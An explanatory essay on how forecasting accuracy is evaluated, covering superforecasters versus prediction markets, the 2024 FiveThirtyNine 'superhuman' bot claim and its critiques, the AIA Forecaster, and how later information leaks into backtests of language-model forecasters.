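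Being right about Iowa is weak evidence that the superforecasters' 52% was a better forecast than Polymarket's 43%. Suppose 52% was exactly the right probability. The superforecasters' Brier score would then be better than Polymarket's by 0.095 if the Democrat won and worse by 0.086 if he lost. Their expected advantage would be only 0.008. It would take about 500 independent races with a similar disagreement for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

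### How a national swing shrinks the sample

Senate races are not independent either. When voters turn against a party, they tend to do so in many states at once, and polls that underestimate a party in Ohio often underestimate it in Iowa too. Some election models account for this. The forecasting site Akashic, in *the 2026 midterms*, ran 50,000 simulated elections in which a shared national error shifted every race, and its median outcome gave the Democrats 51 seats. According to Hanson, the Democrats ended with 56, counting two senators who sit with the party.

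The superforecasters were more optimistic than Polymarket about the Democrats in all five races that produced their lead. If those races were independent, Polymarket's prices implied only a 3% chance that all five Democrats would win (0.43 × 0.26 × 0.74 × 0.75 × 0.53). If a single national swing decided every race, all five would win whenever the weakest of them did, which Polymarket put at 26%. The true chance lies somewhere between 3% and 26%, so even if Polymarket had priced each race correctly, the superforecasters' good result could have been anything from fairly rare to unremarkable.

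Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size. When *n* results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as uncertain as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 16 races and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 6 races, and with a correlation of 0.3 it is about 3. The relevant correlation is between the gaps in score, and those gaps move together when one forecaster leans toward the same party in race after race.

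An election night tests which way forecasters leaned more than how well they separated one race from another. G. Elliott Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reported that his model gave the Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House, against 94.5% at Polymarket and 84% at the lowest of the rivals he listed. When a single question resolves yes, the forecaster who gave the highest probability always scores best. A Republican upset would have reversed that ranking. Morris also compared forecasts of individual races, which is a better test, but the same swing affects every race.

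Good Judgment published the comparison itself, and its post mentions no announcement of the test before the election. The company had sent the forecasts to its paying newsletter subscribers before the election, but it could have chosen the races, date and market, and whether to publish a comparison at all, after the results were known. The post covers 16 of that year's 35 Senate races and doesn't explain why, though these may be the only ones the company had forecast.

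Some of those choices look harmless, or even worked against the company. Kalshi's odds of a Democratic Senate were within half a point of Polymarket's, so using a different market would probably have changed little. An earlier date would have made the superforecasters look better on Kansas. A week before the election they were at 52% and Polymarket was at 38%, which would have given them a lead of 0.15 instead of 0.018. Markets are also hardest to beat late in a campaign. According to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), they did no better than election forecasts for most of the race and improved as the election approached.

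Good Judgment has a longer series of comparisons on central bank decisions. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* includes every meeting and every day for which both sides had forecasts, which leaves much less room for choice than a single date does. Good Judgment's forecasters won that comparison too, and in December 2025 the company reported that they had beaten futures markets for a third year in a row. Good Judgment also publishes these results itself, and a company that sells forecasts has little reason to advertise a defeat. Even so, repeated wins on a fixed type of question are better evidence than one election. The Senate result is consistent with a real advantage over the market, but by itself it would be weak evidence.

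Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices on political questions were too close to 50%. A forecaster who moved a 74% favorite to 85%, as the superforecasters did in Ohio, would be correcting this bias. A much simpler rule, such as moving every political price somewhat further from 50%, could also beat the market for the same reason. Good Judgment did not test its forecasters against such a rule.

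### A million forecasts from the crowd

A record is much harder to cherry-pick when researchers score everything on a platform. In October 2026, PNAS published a study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, from a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, describes about a million resolved contracts with horizons from hours to years. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) puts the count at 1,014,122, over ten years and 12 subject areas, on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus.

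The researchers mainly tested calibration. Across platforms and most subjects, events to which the crowds gave a *p*% chance happened about *p*% of the time. The crowds were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. But they consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events connected with elections.

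The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, summed up the main result with "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objected that a perfectly calibrated forecast can be useless, and gave the example of a sports market in which every team has a 50% chance of winning. Decker prefers the Brier score, which statisticians can split into three parts. Group the *N* forecasts by the probability they stated, so that *n*ₖ forecasts gave the probability *p*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of those events happened. If *ō* is the share of all the events that happened, then

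Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first term is the calibration error. The second improves the score of forecasters who sort events into groups that turn out differently, and the third depends only on the questions. The market that always gives a 50% chance scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. One that gives every game a 0% or 100% chance of a win and is wrong 1% of the time scores 0.0001 − 0.2401 + 0.25 = 0.01, although its calibration is slightly worse.

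NEWSru.co.il reports that accuracy in the PNAS study rose as events approached, mainly because participants got better at telling what would happen from what would not. Decker found that market prices consistently beat other available forecasts, except sports bookmakers' odds, which are themselves market prices. In Decker's data, markets with more money in them were not systematically more accurate.

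Even a data set of a million contracts has some selection bias. The study could include only questions that had resolved, and a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. The long-range questions will therefore lean toward events that happened, which makes the crowd's probabilities for them look too low. Contracts that depend on the same event also shrink the effective sample. This hardly affects the broad finding, because there are so many contracts, but it matters more for the errors in particular subjects. Ten years contain only a handful of US national elections, so a few swings that affected many contracts at once could account for much of the apparent bias on election questions.

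## FiveThirtyNine: the 2024 claim of a superhuman forecasting bot

On September 8, 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, announced a forecasting bot that it called superhuman. It named the bot FiveThirtyNine, a play on FiveThirtyEight, the election forecasting site that Nate Silver founded. Silver had recently guessed that superhuman AI forecasters were 15 or 20 years away. The bot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones surpassed long ago, so we can learn little about today's systems from its faults. But other researchers publicly checked the claim within days, so it is a well-documented example of how a few ordinary choices can lead to a headline about superhuman forecasting.

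*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng et al., 2024) reported that the bot did about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and concluded that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine". On Twitter, this became the claim that AI "can predict the future at a superhuman level". FutureSearch reported that the thread had more than half a million views within two days.

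### From search to probability

A user types in a question, such as whether Donald Trump will win the 2024 election. The bot prompts GPT-4o to act as an AI that is superhuman at forecasting and to write search queries. The program runs the searches and gives the news and opinion articles to the model, which summarizes the key facts, lists reasons for and against the event, and rates the strength of each. The model then weighs the reasons, adjusting for the news media's bias toward negative and sensational stories, and writes down a tentative probability. Finally, the bot prompts the model to do a sanity check, after which it can adjust its number. Its final probability that Trump would win was 52%.

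The developers did not train GPT-4o any further and added only a prompt and search. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the announcement appeared as *AI forecasting bots incoming*, wondered how much these additions improved the forecasts. One asked ordinary ChatGPT for the chance that China lands on the moon before 2050 and got 85%, the same as the bot's answer. The commenter reported similar matches on a few other questions. This suggests that the additions made little difference, but confirming it would require scoring both versions on the same test.

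### A lead of 0.0018

The developers backtested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The questions were about events after October 2023, which the developers took as the end of GPT-4o's training data. They set the search engine to return only articles from before a cutoff date. They reported 87.7% accuracy (±1.4 points) for the bot and 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. If accuracy means the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, the crowd was right on 154 questions and the bot on about 155, averaged over five attempts.

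A four-page technical report also gave Brier scores, where lower is better. The crowd scored 0.0952 and the bot 0.0999. After the developers applied a correction called Platt scaling, the bot's score improved to 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd's.

Platt scaling replaces each probability *p* with a new probability *q*, using the rule

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*

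where *a* and *b* are the two numbers that best fit a set of resolved questions. If *b* is 0, a forecast of 50% stays where it is. A value of *a* above 1 stretches the other forecasts away from 50%, so that with *a* = 1.5 a forecast of 80% becomes 89% and one of 20% becomes 11%. A value below 1 pulls them in, and with *a* = 0.5 the 80% becomes 67%. The number *b* moves every forecast up or down, which helps if a model says yes too readily.

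Scaling is a legitimate way to improve a bot. Language models have consistent tendencies, such as hedging, that a fitted rule can correct, and Metaculus later found that scaling lowered its own bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But the developers scaled only the bot's forecasts. Crowds can also be too cautious, which is why the Good Judgment Project's best method pushed its combined forecasts toward 0 or 1. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the human forecasts had been scaled too.

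A small improvement in the crowd's forecasts would have changed the result. If a group of forecasts is off by *d* on average, so that events given a 70% chance happen 74% of the time, correcting the error lowers the Brier score by *d*². The bot's lead was 0.0018, the square root of which is 0.042, so scaling the crowd's probabilities would have erased the lead if they were typically off by a little over four percentage points. Crowds are usually well calibrated, so the correction might have gained them less than that, and nobody published a comparison between the bot and the scaled crowd forecasts.

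The lead was also small enough to be due to chance. If the paired differences between the bot's scores and the crowd's had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error on 177 questions would be 0.1 / √177, or about 0.0075, four times the lead. A lead of 0.0018 would need about 12,000 questions to reach two standard errors. The unscaled bot's deficit of 0.0047 would also be within one standard error, so neither the loss nor the win reliably distinguishes the bot from the crowd.

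Under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the scaled bot's lead runs from −0.013 to 0.017. That would place the bot close to the crowd, a remarkable result for 2024. The result's credibility depended on whether the bot had really been forecasting.

### Information from after the cutoff

Backtests are vulnerable to leakage, in which later information reaches the forecaster, and critics soon found two ways this could have happened here, the first through GPT-4o's training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that commenters, especially the AI researcher Neel Nanda, found signs that the model had information about events after October 2023, including an earthquake that November. Danny Halawi, who had built a similar forecasting system at Berkeley, noticed that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as Speaker of the US House, a post he won in late October 2023. The Metaculus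 data included a question about the speakership.

The search engine could also return text written after the cutoff date. A forum reader tested the developers' own example, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024, by searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 19, 2024, because the publisher had kept editing the page without changing the publication date in its code.

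These findings show that answers could have leaked, but not how much leaks helped the bot. Halawi tested that more directly by running the developers' code on 324 other questions, all of which opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Even if the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.011, and the gap of 0.054 would be nearly five times as large, so luck does not explain it. However, Halawi had a competing system and published the result in a Twitter thread, without the detail of a paper, and one forum reader wanted somebody else to repeat the experiment before trusting it.

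The bot was free to use, so people also posted its strangest answers. Alexander asked for the chance that Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 residents in 2027, and the bot gave 35%, the same chance it gave for 100,000 residents in 2028. Other users got a 35% chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 and 30% that it would have one before 2040, although the second period includes the first. These examples were also selected, because people looked for absurd answers to post and nobody counted the sensible ones. They prove that the bot could contradict itself, but not that it was inaccurate on average.

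On September 16, 2024, one skeptic gave the bot ten questions that were about to close on Manifold and Metaculus and recorded its answers beside the human forecasts. The bot gave Jimmy Carter a 35% chance of reaching his hundredth birthday, two weeks away, while the forecast on Manifold was 95%. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would completely ban YouTube by October 1, while the Metaculus forecast was 2%. Carter turned 100, and Russia did not impose the ban. The human forecast was closer to the outcome on all ten questions. The bot's Brier score works out to 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, and the human forecasts score 0.12. Ten questions is a small sample, and the developers had acknowledged that the bot did poorly on events about to resolve. But the questions were still open, so neither the bot nor the human forecasters could have benefited from later information.

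### How the developers replied

One developer replied that the team had screened out leaked articles more carefully than the critics assumed. The forum reader who had found the updated article rechecked the code and confirmed that it looked for tags recording when a page was last changed, but doubted that publishers filled in those tags reliably. The technical report did not describe the screening, which made the developers' defense harder to assess.

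Phan and colleagues explained that by "superhuman" they meant roughly crowd-level accuracy, not better in every respect. They compared the bot to image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman on the standard ImageNet test even though specially altered pictures can fool them. The comparison is a fair answer to the odd forecasts, since a system can fail on strange questions and still be more accurate than people on average. It doesn't answer the leakage problem, because it only works if the average came from a sound test.

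FutureSearch's critique, published that same month, opened by disclosing that much of the company's own work would be obsolete if a simple prompt around GPT-4o could be superhuman. The critique also misread the technical report's statement that the team had sampled five forecasts per question. FutureSearch took these to be the forecasts of five random humans, which would have made the human baseline much weaker than the crowd. Readers pointed out that the five forecasts were probably the bot's own, and the company withdrew the claim.

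Metaculus invited the team to test the claim by entering the bot in its live tournament and offered to pay the running costs. Based on the public evidence, the claim was unproven when the Center made it, and Halawi's test suggests it was also false.

### Other headlines from 2024

FutureSearch examined three other papers from that year and judged one of them by far the best of the four. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested their system on 914 questions from five platforms, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. They had tuned the system on separate, earlier questions. Overall it trailed the crowd by 0.030, but the abstract added that "in some settings" it did better. The paper gives the scores for each setting:

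| Forecasts included | Share of all forecasts | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| At least five relevant articles found | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| First three of five forecast dates | 84% | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| All three conditions at once | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

In the last row, the system leads by 0.007 on about a fifth of the forecasts. It must have trailed by roughly 0.04 on the rest. The condition on the crowd's own forecast matters most. When a well-calibrated crowd forecasts between 30% and 70%, its expected Brier score is between 0.21 and 0.25, close to the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. The crowd's advantage is on questions where it has a firm view, and the condition excludes all of them.

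Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) relays the researchers' argument for this selection, which is that people forecast only when they feel like it and can avoid questions they feel unsure about, so a machine should be able to choose too. That would justify letting the system skip questions it found hard, but it is a weaker reason for skipping questions the crowd found easy. The paper did print every row, so readers could see what the researchers had selected from. It also contains a sturdier finding than the one in the abstract. In all five rows, averaging the system's forecast with the crowd's gave a better Brier score than either alone, so the system was adding something the crowd had missed.

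Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, avoided leakage altogether by putting 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 language models within 48 hours of each question's opening. They compared the models' median answer with the median of the human participants. The models scored 0.20 and the humans 0.19 (p = 0.85). With only 31 questions, a non-significant difference was almost certain. The standard error of the difference was about 0.04, so the models could have scored 0.08 worse than the humans without a significant result. The team also used a test meant for two separate samples, although the models and humans had answered the same questions and a paired test would usually have been more sensitive.

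The researchers' main analysis plan, published in advance, covered the test for a difference. The wide margin of 0.081 belongs to a second test, for equivalence, which they added afterward and labeled exploratory. Critics found a coding error in the equivalence test, which the team acknowledged and corrected. The paper's title also changed. In the version that *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* cites, the models "match" human crowd accuracy, and in the later version they "rival" it.

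Schoenegger and colleagues also did not headline GPT-4's individual score of 0.15, which was well ahead of the human crowd's 0.19. GPT-4 was the best of 12 models on 31 questions, so some of its lead was probably luck, and the researchers found no significant difference between it and the humans after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Hsieh, Fu and Chen (2024), in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, built agents that alternate between reasoning and actions, such as searching Google or running Python code. FutureSearch objected to the weak benchmark and to the timing of the comparison. The Manifold prices came from April 15, 2024, but the agents made their forecasts on a later, unstated date, with only Google's date filter to screen out news published in between. FutureSearch also sampled the agents' reasoning and found that the agents had invented base rates and figures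 for their simulations after failing to find real data.

Papers that reported a gap between models and human forecasters attracted less notice. Pratt and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), found that the models still struggled. People who learned about AI forecasting from widely shared posts in 2024 would have been more likely to see reports of success, whatever the full set of studies showed.

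### How choices made after seeing the data create winners

Testing a bot requires many decisions, most with several defensible answers. Phan and colleagues had to decide how many forecasters a question needed for its crowd forecast to count. A discussion on Manifold indicates that they chose 20, but 10 or 50 would also have been reasonable. Their main measure could have been accuracy, the Brier score or the logarithmic score. They could have scaled the probabilities or left them unchanged, and scored the bot's five attempts separately or averaged them into one forecast. These four decisions alone allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 versions of the test.

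Suppose that the bot and the crowd are equally good. A single version, fixed in advance, will put the bot ahead half the time. If the researchers look at *k* versions and report the most favorable one, the chance of a win rises. It rises less than it would with separate tests, because the versions share most of their questions. If the results follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one version favors the bot is

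*k* / (*k* + 1)

That gives 67% for two versions, 83% for five and 90% for nine. A bot that is slightly worse than the crowd also becomes more likely to beat it with each version tried.

This can happen even when a researcher is honest and never runs all the versions. They may see the bot lose narrowly, apply a sensible correction, and stop because the bot is now ahead. If the bot had won at first, they might never have looked for a correction. The analysis looks like a single test, but the choice of test depended on the data. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths.

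Nothing public shows that FiveThirtyNine's developers worked this way. Platt scaling is a standard step that they may have planned from the start, and they published the unscaled score that made the criticism possible. But when one optional step changes the winner, readers need to know when the researchers chose it. The simplest way to show this is to publish a plan beforehand, as Schoenegger and colleagues did.

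### What people claimed next

Later claims were often more careful about which humans the models had beaten. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and wrote that the best ones "ostensibly surpass the human crowd" but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Alexander headed his 2024 item on FiveThirtyNine "Probably No Superintelligent Forecaster Yet", then titled a July 2026 post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

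FutureSearch also changed its position. In 2024 it thought it very unlikely that any AI forecaster was close to the crowd. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says of superhuman forecasting, "we now claim that level has arrived". The company had a commercial interest both times, first in doubting a rival and then in promoting its own product. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, from Good Judgment, a company with the opposite interest, treats claims that AI has surpassed superforecasters as hypotheses until both sides answer the same questions at the same time.

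In the month FiveThirtyNine was announced, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, reported Brier scores of 0.122 for the best language model and 0.096 for superforecasters. Two years later, the best AI systems were close to top human forecasters in live tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* rated the best of them above the wisdom of crowds, the level FiveThirtyNine's developers had claimed.

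## Testing on past events: how later information gets in

FiveThirtyNine's developers tested their bot on resolved questions because live tests are slow. A team testing a new prompt on open questions may wait months for enough of them to resolve, and by then a better model may be out. A backtest on resolved questions gives a score the same day, but developers have to keep the forecaster from learning answers that anyone can now look up.

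An ordinary statistical model is easy to test on past events. As FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out, a rule that buys shares with low prices relative to earnings contains no knowledge of the world, so its makers can feed it old data and see how it would have done. Nobody can test a human trader this way, because she can't forget how the Brexit vote went. Language models have the same problem, but only for events before their training data ends. Developers can test them on later events, which usually leaves a window of several months. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, and therefore the fewest past questions left for a fair test.

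### The AIA Forecaster

In November 2025, AIA Labs, a research group at the hedge fund Bridgewater, published one of the most carefully documented backtests behind a claim of expert-level forecasting. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AIA Forecaster* that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first work that "verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting at scale".

Ten copies of o3, an OpenAI model, research each question separately. Each copy chooses its own searches, runs more if the results leave gaps, and gives a probability. A supervisor model reads the reasoning of all ten and looks for disagreements, such as different figures for how often similar events have happened. It runs more searches to settle them and proposes a new probability. The system uses the supervisor's number if the supervisor reports high confidence, and otherwise averages the ten. Because language models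 tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, the system then uses Platt scaling to move the forecast further from 50%. The team set the scaling factor *a* at √3, about 1.73, which turns a forecast of 60% into 67% and one of 80% into 92%.

On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, one copy alone scored 0.1182, the average of ten copies scored 0.1140, and adding the supervisor lowered that to 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecaster median of 0.1110. Scaling the system's forecasts lowered its score to 0.1076, slightly better than the median. Scaling had also turned a narrow loss into a narrow win for FiveThirtyNine, but here the developers took the scaling factor from an earlier paper instead of fitting it to the test questions. They also scaled the superforecasters' forecasts, and their system stayed ahead even when they used the factor that suited the superforecasters best.

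| Test | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Opponent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecaster median, 0.1110 | 0.15 |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.1099 | Superforecaster median, 0.1152 | 0.09 |
| Market questions from the original set | 76 | 0.0753 | Superforecaster median, 0.0740 | 0.43 |
| Busy prediction markets, 2025 | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 | 0.06 |
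| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.1002 | Market price, 0.1111 | none given |

The p-value of 0.15 is more informative than most nonsignificant results because the test was large. It implies a standard error of about 0.002 to 0.003 for the gap, so within the 95% interval the system is at most about 0.003 behind the superforecasters. That would be good evidence of parity on these questions if no later information leaked into the backtest. The interval is probably too narrow, since all the questions started from one date and many must have depended on the same events. The updated set draws on the same benchmark and its questions start resolving on the same day, so the system's win there is not independent confirmation.

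The team also compared search services, ways of combining forecasts, and correction methods on the original set, and used whichever scored best at each step. Some of the 0.0034 lead may therefore come from fitting the design to those questions.

On the busy markets, the system's forecasts were less accurate than the market price. Those 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 markets, each at five dates, so they carry less information than 1,610 independent forecasts would. A weighted average that gave the system's forecast one-third of the weight and the price two-thirds scored 0.106, better than either alone.

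The live test removes the problem of leakage. For a week in August 2025 the team recorded forecasts on about 250 open markets a night, and 64 markets had closed by August 26. The system's lead over the market price was 0.011. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error would be 0.019, so the result could easily be luck, and the team wrote that 64 markets were too few to show a real difference. The test also compared the system with market prices, not with the superforecasters in the headline. The claim to match superforecasters was therefore plausible but unproven in late 2025, and it depended on how well the team had kept later information out of its backtest.

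### The audit behind the 1.65%

Alur and colleagues told the search service to return nothing from after the forecast date and blocked pages that repeatedly leaked later information. They also had a language model flag search results that contained such leaks, and they checked 502 results by hand. The model had flagged 81 of these, but only 16 were real leaks, and it had missed 9 leaks among the other 421. From this the team estimated that 1.65% of all 4,411 search results leaked later information.

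The true share may be nearly twice that. The team estimated how many leaks the judge missed by assuming it caught 64% of them, as it did in the hand-checked sample (16 of 25). But flagged results made up 16% of that sample and only 5% of the full set, so 64% is too high for the full set. If 9 in every 421 unflagged results leaked, as in the sample, the total share of leaked results is about 3%.

The leaks the judge caught made little difference. Removing every flagged response worsened the unscaled score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags worsened it to 0.1166, a loss of 0.0007, or about a fifth of the lead over the superforecasters. Neither check covers the leaks the judge missed. Search as a whole had improved the score by 0.009, so missed leaks could in principle account for the lead, but their effect would have to be several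 times larger than that of the leaks the team found.

The team got a very different result in a side experiment, when it ran several candidate base models on the busy-market questions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, beating o3 (0.1242), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (0.1195) and even the market price. The audit then showed that 17% of the model's searches had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and the team called the score "a mirage". Without the audit, it would have looked as if an open model had beaten the market. Choosing among many systems by backtest score favors whichever one makes the most of leaked answers, just as a forecasting contest with many entrants favors the lucky.

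### Edited pages, modern rankings and loose cutoffs

Most leaks in the AIA audit came from pages that had changed after publication. Such pages often keep their old date and so pass a date filter, as a critic of FiveThirtyNine had shown. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. In the AIA audit, a search about shares in the fashion company Tapestry with a July 2024 cutoff returned a page whose live price display showed the share price from July 2025.

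An old article's web page can contain newer information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a date-filtered search for evidence on a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2016 article whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it omits. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the two countries' conflicts that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

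Search results can also leak later information even when every page is old, unedited and correctly dated, because the search engine ranks old pages with its present-day system. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", limiting results to before December 2018. Although Wuhan is a very large city, the results prominently featured its Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, even though the date had no special link to American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The researchers could not prove that later events had shaped these rankings, but that is the likely explanation. A bot forecasting as if it were 2018 would get a hint that no forecaster had at the time, and checking the pages one by one would not remove it.

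Later information can also get in through what the model learned in training. Companies publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users when answers become unreliable, and do not promise that the model saw nothing later. FiveThirtyNine's test was affected because GPT-4o had information about events after its stated cutoff of October 2023. Paleka and colleagues found that the model denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, but described their November 15 meeting when told that its cutoff was November 2023. This is not conclusive, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October and the model may have guessed the date. Companies can also add later facts through the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. Anthropic's instructions for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's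 cutoff.

Developers don't always report model cutoff dates consistently. The AIA paper gives o3's cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates are before the first forecasts in July 2024, so the discrepancy probably didn't affect the results.

### When the question reveals the answer

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 is given a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If the question has already resolved, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The forecaster can work this out without knowing anything about her health or her death in 2022. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. It happens whenever a question can resolve early with only one of its answers.

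Some published tests include questions whose answers can be inferred from the fact that they have already resolved. Halawi and colleagues' 2024 data set contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have resolved that question so early. At least 3.8% of the questions in that data set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another group's. If a forecaster that spots the pattern scores 0 on a tenth of the questions, where it would otherwise have scored 0.2, its average improves by 0.02. That is about six times the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters.

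A forecaster can use the clue only if it knows, or guesses, that it is in a backtest. As a precaution on their busy-market questions, Alur and colleagues told the system each market's advertised closing date but not the date it actually resolved. Developers who tune a bot on old questions face a subtler version of the problem, because the bot would be rewarded for saying yes whenever the deadline is far away.

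Besides survivorship bias, questions written afterward from news reports have a related flaw. Reporters cover surprising events that happened but rarely cover dull events that did not. One data set built this way asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. The data set's makers tried to fix this by adding altered questions with the opposite answer. Paleka and colleagues still found that weak classifiers could use shortcuts like this to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. They also estimated, in what they call a subjective judgment, that over 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand.

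### How often search leaks, and what it is worth

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often date filters fail. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, wrote 10 to 20 searches for each, and told Google to return only pages from before the question opened. A language model then rated each of the 38,879 pages on a scale from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (directly reveals the answer). Two people checked 134 of the ratings and agreed with the model on 76%, and most of the ratings they disagreed on differed by one point.

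For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major leakage, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. El Lahib and colleagues added the search engine DuckDuckGo in the published version, and its figures were 81% and 55%.

Only about 3% of the Google pages had major leakage, but each question drew on about 100 pages. If a share *r* of search results leak independently and a forecaster reads *k* of them for each question, the chance that at least one leaks is

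1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ

At the AIA audit's rate of 1.65%, if leaks were independent, 15% of questions would have at least one leaked result among 10 search results, and 56% would among 50. Leaks cluster on certain questions, so the real shares would be lower, but a small percentage of search results can still affect a large percentage of questions.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how much the leaks helped by giving gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, almost the same as with no pages (0.244), and 0.108 with only the leakiest pages. This gap is closer to a worst case than to a typical inflation, because all 93 questions in the test were chosen for having at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw the leaky pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally surround them. A real system would find some of the leaky pages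 and miss others.

Later information appears on a smaller share of the pages for newer questions, because publishers have had less time to update those pages. It appeared on more than 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022, and on 27% for questions from 2025. Most of it was harmless, but the trend is a reason to prefer backtests on recent events.

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), from a Google-led team, tested whether careful checking can reduce the problem. A search agent collected news events relevant to forecasts about stocks, commodities, weather, electricity and politics, and 47 specialists audited 500 of them. Without checking, 43 of the agent's results (8.6%) contained later information. When two further agents had to agree on an event's truth and publication date for it to be kept, the count fell to 8 (1.6%), and five of those were off by only a day. The checking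 discarded between 24% and 73% of the events, depending on the subject, and the publication date was still wrong in about a fifth of cases. The 1.6% is a rate per event, so it is comparable to the 3% of Google's pages, not the 71% of questions.

### Testing what a model remembers

Cleaning up the search results doesn't remove later information from the model's own memory. Some developers have tried instructing the model to use only what it knew before a certain date. Li and colleagues tested this with 9 models on 477 Metaculus questions, some that resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff and others that resolved after every cutoff. They told the models to ignore everything after January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap between the groups.

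Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem either. Models trained for reasoning produced explanations free of later facts 98.8% of the time, but their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models (0.097 against 0.067). Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor way to check for leakage.

The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. Easier questions therefore can't explain DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions, but its fresher background knowledge might, since that helps even a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome.

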